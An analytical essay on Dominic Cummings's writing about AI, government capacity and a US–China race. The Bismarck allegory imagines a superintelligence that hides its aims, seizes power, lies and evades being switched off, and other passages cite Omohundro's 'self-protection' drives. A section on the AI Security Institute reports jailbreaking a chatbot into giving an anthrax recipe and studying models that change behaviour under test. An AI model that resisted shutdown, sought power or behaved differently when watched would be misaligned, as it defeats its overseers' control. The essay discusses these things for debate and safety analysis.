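# Dominic Cummings's Substack on AGI, national security and China

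## Dominic Cummings, his Substack and his case about AI

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist who writes about artificial intelligence as a matter of state power. He publishes mainly in a paid Substack newsletter, which also covers British elections, the war in Ukraine and nineteenth-century diplomacy. He thinks advanced AI may kill people on a very large scale and that Western governments are unfit to deal with it. He also opposes an American race to dominate China, the remedy favoured by many who share his alarm about security.

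Cummings directed Vote Leave, the campaign that won the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. From July 2019 to November 2020 he was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and set up a data science team in No 10, the prime minister's office. He has a degree in history and claims no technical authority. He called himself "extremely non-expert but interested" at the end of *On the referendum #31* (2019), a long blog post on AI and nuclear weapons. In *Snippets 10*, he dates his interest to 2000, when he read Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and recalls arriving at No 10 in a T-shirt from a visit to OpenAI, more than three years before it released ChatGPT.

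### The Substack and its limits

Cummings opened the Substack in June 2021, seven months after he left government. According to Prospect's *Cummings shots* (2024), the Substack costs £10 a month and apparently has tens of thousands of subscribers.

Much of Cummings's writing on AI appears in posts about other subjects. *Snippets 10*, from March 2023, opens with a running commentary on Johnson's evidence to a parliamentary committee about lockdown parties. It then covers an allegory about Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman, followed by AI and Whitehall (the central civil service), and ends with bank runs. In a Snippets post of 13 October 2025, Cummings turns to his favourite larger theme, the decay of what he calls the old regimes, meaning the existing parties, bureaucracies and media of Western states. He expects "slow rot, elite blindness, fast crisis, sudden collapse, regime change",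 and his views on AI are hard to understand without that expectation.

The series "People, Ideas, Machines" is named after a saying of the American military theorist John Boyd and consists mostly of reading notes on war, espionage and government. In *People, Ideas, Machines XVI*, Cummings (2026) lists the instalments so far and connects a few of them to AI. He recommends that people interested in AI safety and security read his notes on R. V. Jones, who worked on British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. He recommends his notes on American wartime production to people arguing about AI, drones and supply chains. He accompanies the instalment on James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, with a warning not to bet on Washington beating China at intelligence work.

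Some of the posts are very long. Cummings (2026) explains in *AI and power* that he began a short piece on the flight home from the San Francisco Bay Area, that it kept growing, and that he had no time to prune it. He calls the result working notes and his own views "highly incoherent", which is candid but limits how far anyone can rely on the text. Where two passages conflict, Cummings may have changed his mind, or he may hold both views.

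The paywall is a more serious limit, especially for the recent posts. *On the referendum #31*, the Oxford conversation of 2024 and the AI part of *Snippets 10* are open in full, although Cummings billed the last of these as being for subscribers. The posts of 2026 are only partly open. Cummings (2026), in *#1 AI models, power, politics, and performance*, sets out ten experiments with AI models in the free text, but the verdicts on them are for subscribers. The open text of *AI and power* stops partway through the fourth point of a summary of his views, and that of *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* stops before his detailed notes on Taiwan and China. The paywalled parts of these posts may well contain arguments that are missing from the open text.

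The New Statesman (2025) found it hard to separate "terrified warnings from gleeful rallying cries" in Cummings's warnings of civil unrest in Britain. His AI posts have some of the same mixture. In *AI and power* he hopes that AI will speed up the fall of the old regimes, so he has a motive to expect them to handle it badly. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his evidence about governments carefully.

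### The main texts on AI

- 2019: in *On the referendum #31*, published on his earlier blog, Cummings connects a fast-moving Pentagon AI programme called Project Maven, the bad safety record of nuclear weapons and the unsolved problem of controlling very capable AI.
- March 2023: in *Snippets 10* he describes what he had heard from the AI companies, explains why he expects governments to fail, and separates three meanings of "AI safety".
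- 2023: he posts the first volume of his chronology of Bismarck, a record of some 400 pages that he later recommends to anyone thinking about AI and geopolitics.
- 19 November 2024: in a conversation at New College, Oxford, with the physicist Shivaji Sondhi, which City Journal published in edited form, he doubts that existing states can cope with AI and rejects a plan to race ahead of China.
- 21 April 2026: in *#1 AI models, power, politics, and performance* he tries out AI models on the Bismarck chronology and concludes that a paid model is a more useful assistant than about 99% of members of parliament.
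- 31 May 2026: in *People, Ideas, Machines XVI*, on the Singaporean leader Lee Kuan Yew, he complains that mainstream opinion in Westminster treats AI as both fake and in need of total control.
- 30 October 2026: in *AI and power* he reflects on a visit to the Bay Area and on OpenAI's release, on 6 October, of solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

Cummings also gave the Dwarkesh Podcast an interview of more than two hours, which has a free transcript. One segment uses Bismarck's career as an example of AI misalignment, and another is about Taiwan.

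Over these seven years, Cummings changed his view of how quickly AI would advance far more than his opinion of governments. In 2019 he found expert predictions "all over the place" and included the view of two physicists who would rather bet on fifty to eighty years than on twenty. By October 2026 he was writing that AI had automated the production of better-than-human ideas in mathematics, physics and computer science. His view of politicians had changed little since 2019, when he wrote that many of them still did not understand television.

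### The terms he uses

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Cummings calls it a poorly defined term and jokes that experts may still be arguing about whether AGI exists when an AI system vaporises their conference. He would prefer a name for capabilities dangerous enough to monitor, whether or not people agree to call them AGI. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Cummings replaced "AGI" with "Super-intelligence" in the Bismarck allegory to avoid confusion.

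Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In *On the referendum #31* Cummings explains why this is difficult with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the problem. An AI should have an off switch and let people press it. It should not try to remove the switch or press it itself, and it should still behave this way if it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky adds that with something smarter than its makers, "you have to get it right on the first try".

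Cummings draws a dilemma from this. Secret, centralised systems have a poor security record because outsiders cannot find the flaws and an insider can always be corrupted. Open, decentralised systems become safer through trial and error, but they cannot do so if alignment allows no errors. "Are we snookered?!" he asks, and wonders whether alignment might prove harder than building AGI. The dilemma depends on the premise that alignment must work on the first try, which he adopts from Yudkowsky without arguing for it.

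The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A frontier lab is a company that builds such models. In 2023 Cummings named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as the top three. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and people often count it in GPUs, the chips that do most of this processing.

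The most troublesome term is "AI safety". Cummings wrote in March 2023 that people used it to mean three different things: keeping chatbots from offending political activists, preventing thousands or millions of deaths, and preventing "lights out for everyone", meaning human extinction. He recalled that "alignment" had been a niche technical term five years earlier and that he had never heard a politician use it. Now some people took it to mean aligning a model with the politics of the *New York Times*, and he thought it reasonable for them to be hostile to that.

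The distinction is useful whatever one thinks of his politics. A filter that makes a chatbot polite does nothing to prevent a model from being stolen or escaping control. A politician who despises "AI safety" in the sense of polite chatbots may also vote against measures to prevent theft and loss of control. Cummings himself worries about mass death and extinction.

### His case in five claims

Cummings has summed up his views point by point at least twice, in *Snippets 10* and *AI and power*. The five claims below draw on those summaries and the other texts above.

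1. AI capability is rising faster than politicians think. In *Snippets 10* he reports that the labs' unreleased models were stronger than anything public, and predicts that powerful models would shrink onto smartphones and become open source sooner than politicians expected. He attached dates and multiples to some of this, so it can be checked. The part about what politicians think is harder to pin down. In *AI and power* he looks at the *New York Times*, the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Times* on the day after OpenAI's mathematical release and finds nothing like the coverage that greeted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. That is a fair hit on four news desks, but weak evidence about what ministers believe.

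2. Governments lack the people and the compute to follow it. Cummings wrote in 2023 that almost all the leading specialists worked in companies, and that Whitehall no longer had the expertise even to buy what it needed. Britain had just announced that it might acquire 3,000 GPUs, by his reckoning about a thirtieth of a serious goal. He wanted No 10 to buy around 100,000 as a matter of urgency, so as to have some leverage. This is not the complaint of someone who wants the state to keep out.

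3. The labs are open to espionage. In *On the referendum #31* he says he would "bet a lot" that China and Russia, at least, had hacked DeepMind and its peers. Four years later Cummings allowed that security at a company like Google was good by commercial standards, but thought it no match for intelligence agencies willing to use burglary and blackmail. He argues mainly from precedent, such as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The precedents make theft likely. They don't show how much a thief would gain, since having a design is not the same as having the chips and engineers to use it.

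4. A race for dominance over China invites war. Cummings told his Oxford audience, in the text that City Journal published, that China would take extreme measures to stop an American superintelligence that made its armed forces irrelevant. His reasons come largely from the history of how wars start.

5. Regulation by the old regimes will probably backfire. Cummings expected rules on the normal model to stop many people doing good things while failing to stop, and perhaps encouraging, many bad ones. In Oxford he compared AI with gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He called that problem "almost trivially simple" next to AI, and said that governments had botched it before covid and learned nothing afterwards. The comparison supports a forecast that regulators will fail. It does less to show that they will make things worse, which needs separate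 evidence. For that he points to American health agencies, which in his account held up rapid covid tests when people badly needed them.

The fourth claim needs stressing because Cummings's vocabulary of spies, weapons and great powers can make him sound like a supporter of the race. The best-known case for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that a healthy lead would give the democracies a margin for safety in the most dangerous period. Cummings agrees that superintelligence is a matter of national security. But when Sondhi described a plan to gain a lead of perhaps two years and then negotiate with China from strength, Cummings praised Aschenbrenner's intelligence and said that Beijing would never go along with it. He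 wanted Washington to lower the tension over Taiwan instead.

His third claim supports another argument against the plan, which he did not make in Oxford, that a lead based on secrets is worth little if the secrets leak at once. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that this is a reason to guard the labs better. Cummings would then return to his second claim and ask which government would guard them. Much of his case, including most of his fifth claim, depends on this low opinion of governments. If a competent state could be built, his objection to regulation would be much weaker. Cummings comes close to granting this when he says he sympathises both with people who think there will have to be regulation and with people who expect it to be a car crash.

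He has said less about what should happen instead. In *On the referendum #31* he suggested a new global institution, since he thought the United Nations "worse than useless" for the purpose. He also suggested an alliance of technical people, political renegades and the public to force insiders to act. His more practical advice, in March 2023, called for new money and an appointee who reported to the prime minister and whom the rest of Whitehall knew it had to obey. He thought reformers would also need a second plan, for getting a dysfunctional government to adopt a good plan. Beyond that, he wrote, it was tricky to know what to say in public about what to do.

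## His reports from government and the AI labs, and how his forecasts turned out

Cummings's most direct evidence about the British state comes from the sixteen months he spent in No 10. He told Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that in summer 2019 the prime minister's staff had no file-sharing system, so three people could not write a press release in the same document. Officials argued for months over whether Google Docs or Microsoft Teams was easier for China and Russia to intercept. During the pandemic Cummings and his colleagues got GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to build a system, but by his account No 10 and the Cabinet Office were still fighting over Google Docs and Teams four years after the argument began. Officials also described data projects that had taken two and a half years, of which the work itself took eight to twelve weeks and the rest went on emails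 about legal permission.

Cummings is a good witness to this sort of problem because he was there, and his details are specific enough for colleagues to contradict. Ben Warner, who was the prime minister's chief adviser on data at the time, describes much the same problem in Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, an interview from July 2026. Warner's team bought survey data on public behaviour under emergency rules in the first lockdown, but could no longer buy it that way by the second. Warner is an ally of Cummings and now runs a company through which he would like to sell to Whitehall, so he has his own reasons to complain about procurement.

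### The data science team

In January 2020 Cummings began recruiting people from physics, data science and AI to work for the prime minister. They sat about 30 metres from him, according to the Oxford conversation in City Journal. Warner set up the resulting unit, called 10DS, and Laura Gilbert ran it from September 2020 to January 2025, according to EIT's staff profile *Dr Laura Gilbert*. The Institute for Government's *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves* pointed out that much departmental data was poor, patchy and stuck in old computer systems, which a few clever people in Downing Street could do little about.

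In March 2023, Cummings wrote in *Snippets 10* that Johnson had marginalised the team and that Liz Truss had moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day. In Oxford in November 2024, he said that Keir Starmer, on his first day, had signed off "the destruction of this team", and that the Cabinet Office was now dismantling it.

Other reports support the part about Truss. ConservativeHome's *Why Truss's sweeping reorganisation of the Downing Street operation could spell trouble* (2022) described large parts of No 10 moving to the Cabinet Office in her first days, but didn't mention the data team. *Rishi sets about dismantling Liz's No 10 reforms* (2022), published two months later by the political blog Guido Fawkes, listed the data team among the units she had moved out and reported that Rishi Sunak had left it where she put it.

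The charge against Johnson is harder to judge. Guido Fawkes' *No 10 to beef up Cummings's data unit* (2021) reported that No 10 was advertising two more jobs in the unit three months after Cummings left, but Johnson could have let the unit grow and still ignored it.

The claim about Starmer fails. Georgia Gould, answering for the Cabinet Office in UK Parliament's *10 Downing Street* (2024), said the team had 21 full-time-equivalent staff on 31 July 2024, nearly four weeks after Starmer took office, and a budget of £2.347 million for the year. On 19 November, the day Cummings spoke in Oxford, Gould told MPs that data science capabilities in the prime minister's office "remain the same", in UK Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2024). A minister's assurance is weak evidence by itself, and some people may still have left unhappily. Later events are better evidence. Sylvester (2025), in *Robots at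 No 10*, reported that twenty outside technologists were about to join 10DS as "innovation fellows". In the summer of 2026 the team was still hiring, at up to £92,802 a year, and still promising recruits an audience with the prime minister, according to 10DS's *No10 Data Scientist / Economist*.

Cummings may have confused 10DS with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which Gilbert also directed. Hansard (2024) records Starmer's decision to move the Incubator from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Someone who heard about the move from friends inside government could well have described it as the end of the team. Alternatively, officials may have proposed closing 10DS and later dropped the plan.

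The team outlived its removal by Truss, so the two accounts can both be true. UKRI (2023), the national research funder, was still offering fellowships with "10 Downing Street's data science team" in February 2023. The team was therefore less fragile than Cummings suggests. Warner's verdict in 2026 is milder and probably more accurate. It says the fellowship scheme has "real momentum", but governments have not built enough on what 10DS achieved. One detail in Sylvester's report does support Cummings's wider complaint about talent, which is that only ten of 1,500 officials who entered a Whitehall competition for AI ideas passed the maths test.

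His recruitment also raised questions about conflicts of interest. Warner's brother Marc founded Faculty, an AI company that had worked for Vote Leave. *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm* (Armitage, 2020) summarised the Guardian's reporting that Cummings's private consultancy had paid Faculty nearly £260,000 in 2018 and 2019, and that the company had won at least thirteen central government contracts since 2018, including one for £930,000 with the health service's technology arm. Faculty has always said it won its contracts through open and proper procurement, and Armitage does not report that Cummings steered any of them. The worry is about how close Cummings was to the company. In *Snippets 10*, he recommends twelve accounts to follow on AI, including Marc Warner's, without mentioning the connection.

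### What he asked for and what Britain built

By March 2023 Cummings wanted a much bigger effort than 10DS, with new money, an appointee answering to the prime minister, enough technical people for the state at least to know what it was buying, and about 100,000 GPUs. He modelled the appointment on the one made for covid vaccines in 2020, and he thought Whitehall would not move quickly unless the prime minister made AI a personal priority.

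Cummings called the government's possible 3,000 GPUs "about 30X less than a serious goal", which he set at 100,000. His arithmetic is roughly right, since 100,000 is 33 times 3,000. The only reason he gave for choosing 100,000 was the leverage it would bring.

Within months Britain had done most of the rest. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in No 10 in 2023. He recalled in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government set up a taskforce on the most capable models with an initial £100 million. Its chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth, whose account is another of the twelve Cummings had recommended. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the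 AI Security Institute in February 2025. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) presented the new name as a retreat from the institute's original purpose.

The institute's staff try to make AI models do dangerous things, then tell the companies how they did it. The New York Times watched four of them try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused until they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, then gave them a recipe. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Others at the institute measure what models can do unaided. They found that systems from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who takes about twenty hours. They also study whether chatbots can manipulate people, and whether models detect that they are being tested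 and change their behaviour.

The institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of public money, making it much larger than its American counterpart, which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model that April for fear of what it could do to computer networks, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing. Cummings complained in *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* that the state had pushed brilliant people out to companies like Anthropic. But several institute staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for jobs that, below the senior ranks, pay at most £145,000.

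Cummings was right to expect that the government would buy too few GPUs. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448, nearly twice as many as the purchase he mocked but about a twentieth of the 100,000 he wanted. The institute's entire £360 million, spread over 100,000 GPUs, would come to £3,600 each, far less than a leading AI chip costs. The shortage matters because, as Cummings argued, a government with a very large stock of chips might have had something to bargain with. The institute has no power to regulate, and the companies do not tell it how they train their models, so it sees only what they choose to show.

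Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has come closer to the organisation chart Cummings drew. According to the government's press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Patrick Vallance chairs a new AI Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham, and the government cites the vaccine taskforce as a model. The AI minister attends cabinet, and the AI Security Institute moves to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. But the taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary and the AI minister, Vallance also chairs a regional growth project, and the release announces no new money and no GPUs. The stated aims are growth and better public services, whereas Cummings had wanted the state to bring a danger under control.

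Burnham also abolished the science and technology department. The Institute for Government describes a three-way split of its work, with responsibility for AI going to the centre of government. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* called the two moves contradictory and reported alarm in the industry. Warner had argued before the announcement that a small department "with no levers of power" was the wrong home for technology. Cummings would presumably agree. It is too early to know whether the new arrangement works better.

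In 2023 Cummings dismissed the assumption that the government must have a secret programme following AI closely, writing "No!" He had been out of office for more than two years by then, and a former adviser is badly placed to rule out secret work. GCHQ had people working on AI, including Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director, who was previously a top AI officer there. Cummings himself wrote in the same post that some officials understood the stakes and were getting briefings on unreleased models. His evidence supports a narrower claim, that whatever these officials knew was not influencing the prime minister's office.

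### The forecasts of March 2023

Cummings wrote *Snippets 10* after spending time in San Francisco with people building the next models, and it contains most of his datable predictions. The first is that the labs' models would "maybe" improve "by 10X in a year". This is too vague to score because he did not say whether he meant cost, size, accuracy or some other measure.

He also wrote that within three years there "could" be models orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The multiple has the same defect, but the substance of this forecast is clear enough to call it right. The three years ended in March 2026. In April Anthropic announced a model that it thought too dangerous to release, and that autumn, as Cummings recounts in *AI and power*, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and then posted hundreds of other mathematical results. Nobody who used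 GPT-4 in 2023 would have expected anything like this from it. By his account, many professors were insisting at that time that simply making neural networks bigger would not work, but he listened to the labs, which turned out to be right.

He was right about open models too. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 appeared, Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, which it presented as a match for GPT-4. His prediction about phones came true in a weaker form. Google put a small language model on one of its handsets in December 2023, but the models that run on phones are much less capable than the best ones in data centres. Cummings also said both would happen faster than politicians expected, but this can't be checked because no one recorded what politicians expected.

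Cummings thought American campaigns would very likely use AI in the 2024 elections and said the old British parties would not. He was right about the American campaigns, though the forecast was easy to meet. The Republican National Committee answered Joe Biden's campaign launch in April 2023 with a video made of AI-generated images. His forecast about the British parties is too vague to judge. If he meant that they would not use AI at all, one party worker drafting a leaflet with ChatGPT would refute it, but he probably meant something more serious, such as modelling swing voters. He also expected AI to "upend elections" soon, which it did not do in 2024.

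Cummings also forecast that politicians would go very quickly from ignoring AI to panicking, with people from GCHQ walking into rooms to explain things that sounded like a thriller. He gave no date. The US government eventually behaved much like this. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models, according to the New York Times. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The forecast came true more than three years after he made it, but the path was less simple than he expected, since British ministers paid close attention in 2023 and had turned to other priorities by early 2025.

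He was too gloomy about No 10 in particular. He wrote that it had botched its small window to do useful things and was unlikely to recover, but Sunak announced the institute eight months later. Cummings did better when he passed on what engineers had told him than when he predicted what politicians would do, even though politics is his field.

His warning about espionage is the hardest to score. He argued that commercial security is weak against intelligence agencies, so we should assume hostile states quickly see the labs' new ideas. He pointed to Aldrich Ames, a Soviet mole who ran a counterintelligence branch at the CIA. If an agency whose job is secrecy can't keep out spies, a company that hires from all over the world will struggle to. There has been at least one serious case since, in which American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 with stealing AI trade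 secrets while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The case fits what Cummings described, but it falls well short of showing that foreign governments routinely see what the labs are doing. The absence of more cases doesn't count for much against him either, because a successful operation would stay hidden. His warning is a sensible working assumption for people who run labs, but it remains unproven as a forecast.

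### The newspapers and the mathematics

Cummings's complaint in *AI and power* about four leading news outlets, which he says met OpenAI's October results with "tumbleweed", ought to be easier to check. His contrast with the reception of Andrew Wiles's proof is reasonable as far as it goes. The *New York Times* put Wiles on its front page the morning after he announced the proof in June 1993, without waiting for other mathematicians to check it. (They found a gap, which he closed the following year.)

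But a few paragraphs later Cummings describes flying home from California with "the mainstream news going crazy" about AI, and he lists the solution of Navier–Stokes among the stories. That was a more famous problem than most of those in the October release. The *New York Times* also covered OpenAI's next big result, the refutation of a central conjecture about how hard certain computing problems are, in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). At most, four newsrooms were slow on one day. Cummings has not shown that the leading outlets were ignoring AI's effect on mathematics, and his own account of the flight suggests that they weren't.

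### Who would run a stronger government

Cummings's remedy for most of this is a prime minister's office strong enough to make Whitehall obey, which he calls "the government actually controlling the government". Readers of his earlier post *Regime Change #2* questioned why he would give leaders more power when he thinks recent ones in Britain and America were so useless that huge numbers of people died unnecessarily in the pandemic. Perhaps he believes that anyone able to seize control of the state would also be good at running it. His models are Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, but Mussolini and Stalin also controlled their governments. Or perhaps he expects the real power to pass to advisers like himself, in which case the results would depend on how good those advisers are.

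A defender of Cummings could argue that leaders look incompetent because they cannot act, and that if they could, voters would see the results of bad policies and throw out the people responsible. This argument has some force because it is hard to judge ministers on work they can't direct, and Cummings told Patel that a defence secretary can dismiss only three people in a department of hundreds of thousands. But it assumes that a stronger leader is a better one, and voting leaders out helps less if their first mistake is a war or an AI disaster.

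Cummings in effect answers this in his May 2026 post on Lee Kuan Yew, who built Singapore's government almost from scratch. He argues that a new regime has to begin by recruiting different people, and he puts character above intelligence and both above policy plans. Britain does not need many such people, he writes, but "we need a handful and the chief must be one of them". So he would not give the stronger office to the present sort of politician.

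This removes the contradiction, but the whole problem then becomes choosing the right chief. Cummings offers no way to test people's character before they have power, and his own record is discouraging. He helped Boris Johnson win a large majority as prime minister, and by his account Johnson then marginalised the data team and abandoned the rest of the programme.

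## His arguments from history about superintelligence, war and China

Cummings wants to give the right leader far more power, but he also uses Otto von Bismarck, the leader he has studied longest, as his main warning about AI. Bismarck took charge of the Prussian government in 1862, united Germany under Prussia and stayed in office until 1890. Cummings has worked on a chronology of Bismarck's career for 15 to 20 years, and UnHerd called the first volume "a most impressive feat of scholarship". He has since used Bismarck in an allegory about superintelligence and in trials of AI models. His argument about China relies more on 1914, Cuba and the Cold War.

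### Bismarck as a superintelligence

In *Snippets 10*, Cummings retells Bismarck's career with a "Super-intelligence" in his place. In 1862 the Prussian king is losing a constitutional fight with the liberals. His minister Albrecht von Roon has a brilliant friend, the superintelligence, which seems to be on the king's side. The king has misgivings, but he is desperate, and Roon persuades him to give it power. Professors and lawyers call it shallow and accuse it of "hallucinating". They expect the constitution to restrain it and think someone can switch it off as a last resort.

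The AI beats the liberals, as the king wanted, but it has kept some of its aims secret, above all increasing its own power and freedom to manoeuvre. It writes a new constitution that gives it a uniquely powerful office, and it diverts money into a private network of spies and journalists. Abroad, it works with two of the other great powers to isolate the rest, then drops its partners and repeats the process. The other powers see the trick but can't escape it, and Whitehall officials write memos arguing that Prussia's success is good for Britain.

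Assassins fail, and people who try to remove it end up isolated, disgraced or dead. The more cautious players bargain with it, though everyone knows it lies. A plot to switch it off succeeds only after nearly three decades, when it is old. The successors inherit a powerful army and a set of alliances they do not understand. They let a crucial treaty with Russia lapse, surround themselves with enemies and stumble into the First World War.

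Cummings draws three conclusions:

- Intelligence is inherently dangerous when it comes with psychological insight, operational skill, great speed and few scruples.
- Safety features made for normal people break down against such an agent. The best political operators try to escape constraints, as the best chess players do.
- AI systems trained on the internet will approximate Bismarck's skills more and more closely.

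The story is most useful as an account of the people around the powerful agent. The king takes the risk because he thinks he is about to lose, and the experts mistake an unfamiliar style for stupidity. Each rival has a sensible private reason to make a deal with Bismarck, and together the deals make him stronger. Governments and companies could easily behave the same way towards an AI system that gave them an advantage.

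Bismarck's career fits the "off switch" argument less well. Wilhelm I could have dismissed Bismarck at any time but never did, partly because Bismarck kept threatening to resign and the king thought he could not manage without him. When Wilhelm II wanted him out in March 1890, Bismarck was gone within a week. Patel made a version of this objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Cummings replied that Bismarck was human and "gets really old". Cummings then gave a better answer, which was that Germany's position deteriorated after the dismissal, so people can switch off a system and then discover that they depended on things it did that nobody else understood.

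Cummings also makes Bismarck seem harder to beat than he was. Bismarck's law against socialist organisations ran from 1878 to 1890, yet the Social Democrats won more votes than any other party in the 1890 election. Their strength came from a large membership and a cause that survived police harassment, rather than from a rival genius.

Some differences between an AI system and Bismarck would make the AI more dangerous, and others would make it easier to control. It would not grow old, and its owners or a thief could run thousands of copies at once. But developers can retrain a model, test it in a fake crisis a thousand times and inspect its internal workings, however imperfectly, and nobody could do this with Bismarck. Bismarck also needed a functioning Prussia to govern. Cummings grants that Bismarck was far from a "paperclip maximiser", the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips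 because nobody gave it a reason to stop.

The conclusion about AI trained on the internet is the least well supported. A model trained on Bismarck's letters may learn to write like him, or even to scheme like him when someone asks, without seeking power itself. Cummings had quoted a better argument, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in *On the referendum #31*. Omohundro held that rational systems have "universal drives towards self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency", because these help with almost any goal. The danger would then not depend on what a model's training data included about Prussia, though if Omohundro is wrong, one statesman's career is weak evidence that AI systems will seek power.

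### Ten trials with AI models

In April 2026 Cummings described what happened when he put the chronology itself into AI models. He chose the subject because he knows it well enough to judge the answers without checking everything. He used free and paid models, made no claim to be good at prompting, and set ten tasks:

1. Check the facts in the chronology.
2. Analyse Bismarck's diplomacy of 1862–66 from the viewpoint of Austrian intelligence.
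3. Identify Austria's biggest errors and reason about what would have happened without them.
4. Extract lessons from the chronology and apply them to Western policy on Ukraine.
5. Find and translate primary sources to settle when Prussia and Austria mobilised in 1866, which historians dispute.
6. Report on the predictions of military experts, most of whom expected Austria to win in 1866 and France in 1870.
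7. Research an obscure Austrian intelligence coup of 22 May 1866 and what it might have changed.
8. Detect and analyse conspiracies.
9. Trace how beliefs that elites hardly questioned changed from about 1815.
10. Assess Bismarck's career as an analogy for keeping control of AI.

He also wanted to try the models on questions about Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, and about how Xi Jinping might think about invading Taiwan. He thought a model that had learned from Bismarck's diplomacy might help someone about to enter a crisis meeting by presenting the strongest case against their plan.

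Cummings judged that a paid version of Anthropic's Opus or OpenAI's GPT is worth more to you than about 99% of MPs. He also asked whether five MPs working full time would beat Opus if it had a budget equal to their combined salaries, about £500,000 a year.

He may well be right about political research, but the trials can't establish it. The text outside the paywall describes no blind scoring and no comparison group, such as MPs or parliamentary researchers doing the same ten tasks. Cummings ran the models and graded them himself, and most readers can't check his grading because it is behind the paywall. The one outside opinion he reports is from a couple of people at the frontier of AI, for whom he wrote documents using the Bismarck prompts. They told him the strategy was very good, but this is weak evidence because people often praise work that was written for them.

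Hindsight is another problem, because these models were all trained on text that reveals who won in 1866, which experts at the time did not know. The Ukraine task is also somewhat circular. Cummings chose what went into the chronology and was partly interested in making the models give extra weight to Bismarck's remarks about uncertainty and planning, so any advice he liked may have reflected his own opinions. He could fix much of this easily by giving a few researchers the same pages and a deadline, removing the names and asking historians of 1866 to grade the results.

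### Aschenbrenner's plan and Cummings's reply

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 troops. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, because billions of automated researchers would quickly complete decades of weapons development. He thinks they might even find ways to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them.

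He wants Washington to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He doesn't think a treaty could work earlier. He argues that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by cheating, whereas a few months of secret work on superintelligence might be decisive.

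Cummings expects China to take extreme measures rather than wait for this offer. In City Journal he ridicules the idea that America could explain the new world order to 1.4 billion people and expect them to agree. He recommends reading Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, to understand how such conflicts escalate.

Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point. He wants to make the offer partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, and he expects tremendous incentives for a first strike. His plan therefore depends on getting safely through the months before the offer. China would have to wait while its nuclear deterrent lost its value, then trust a promise that America no longer needed to keep. Cummings's argument is stronger here. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also list preventive war among the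 risks of a race, and think it especially likely when a country can't credibly promise not to dominate the loser.

Cummings adds that leaders misjudge crises even without AI. He cites 1914, 1939 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union had hidden tactical nuclear weapons on the island. Governments had weeks to think in 1914 but may have only 20 minutes in a nuclear crisis. AI would add confusion, because an adversary might not know whether a government or a machine had written a statement or launched a cyberattack.

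### Taiwan

Cummings thinks a catastrophe is most likely to begin in Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, gives the United States and China a further reason to care about the island. Aschenbrenner is just as worried, and asks readers to imagine most of the world's uranium lying under Berlin in 1960. But he treats Taiwan as a danger to get through on the way to winning, whereas Cummings wants to lower the tension first. Cummings says that for decades both American parties accepted that there was one China and asked only that any unification be peaceful. In his account, Joe Biden then confused this position with statements that the White House kept retracting, and Beijing now interprets what America says as a plan to destroy China.

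When Patel defended strategic ambiguity, the policy of leaving open whether America would fight for Taiwan, Cummings replied that Britain "gave strategic ambiguity a great run out in summer 1914". But the example supports two opposite policies, since Britain could have ended the ambiguity either by making clear that it would stay out or by telling Germany early that it would fight. Some historians think an early warning might have restrained Germany. His mention of 1939 is even more awkward for his argument, since opponents of concessions usually cite the years before it as proof that concessions fail.

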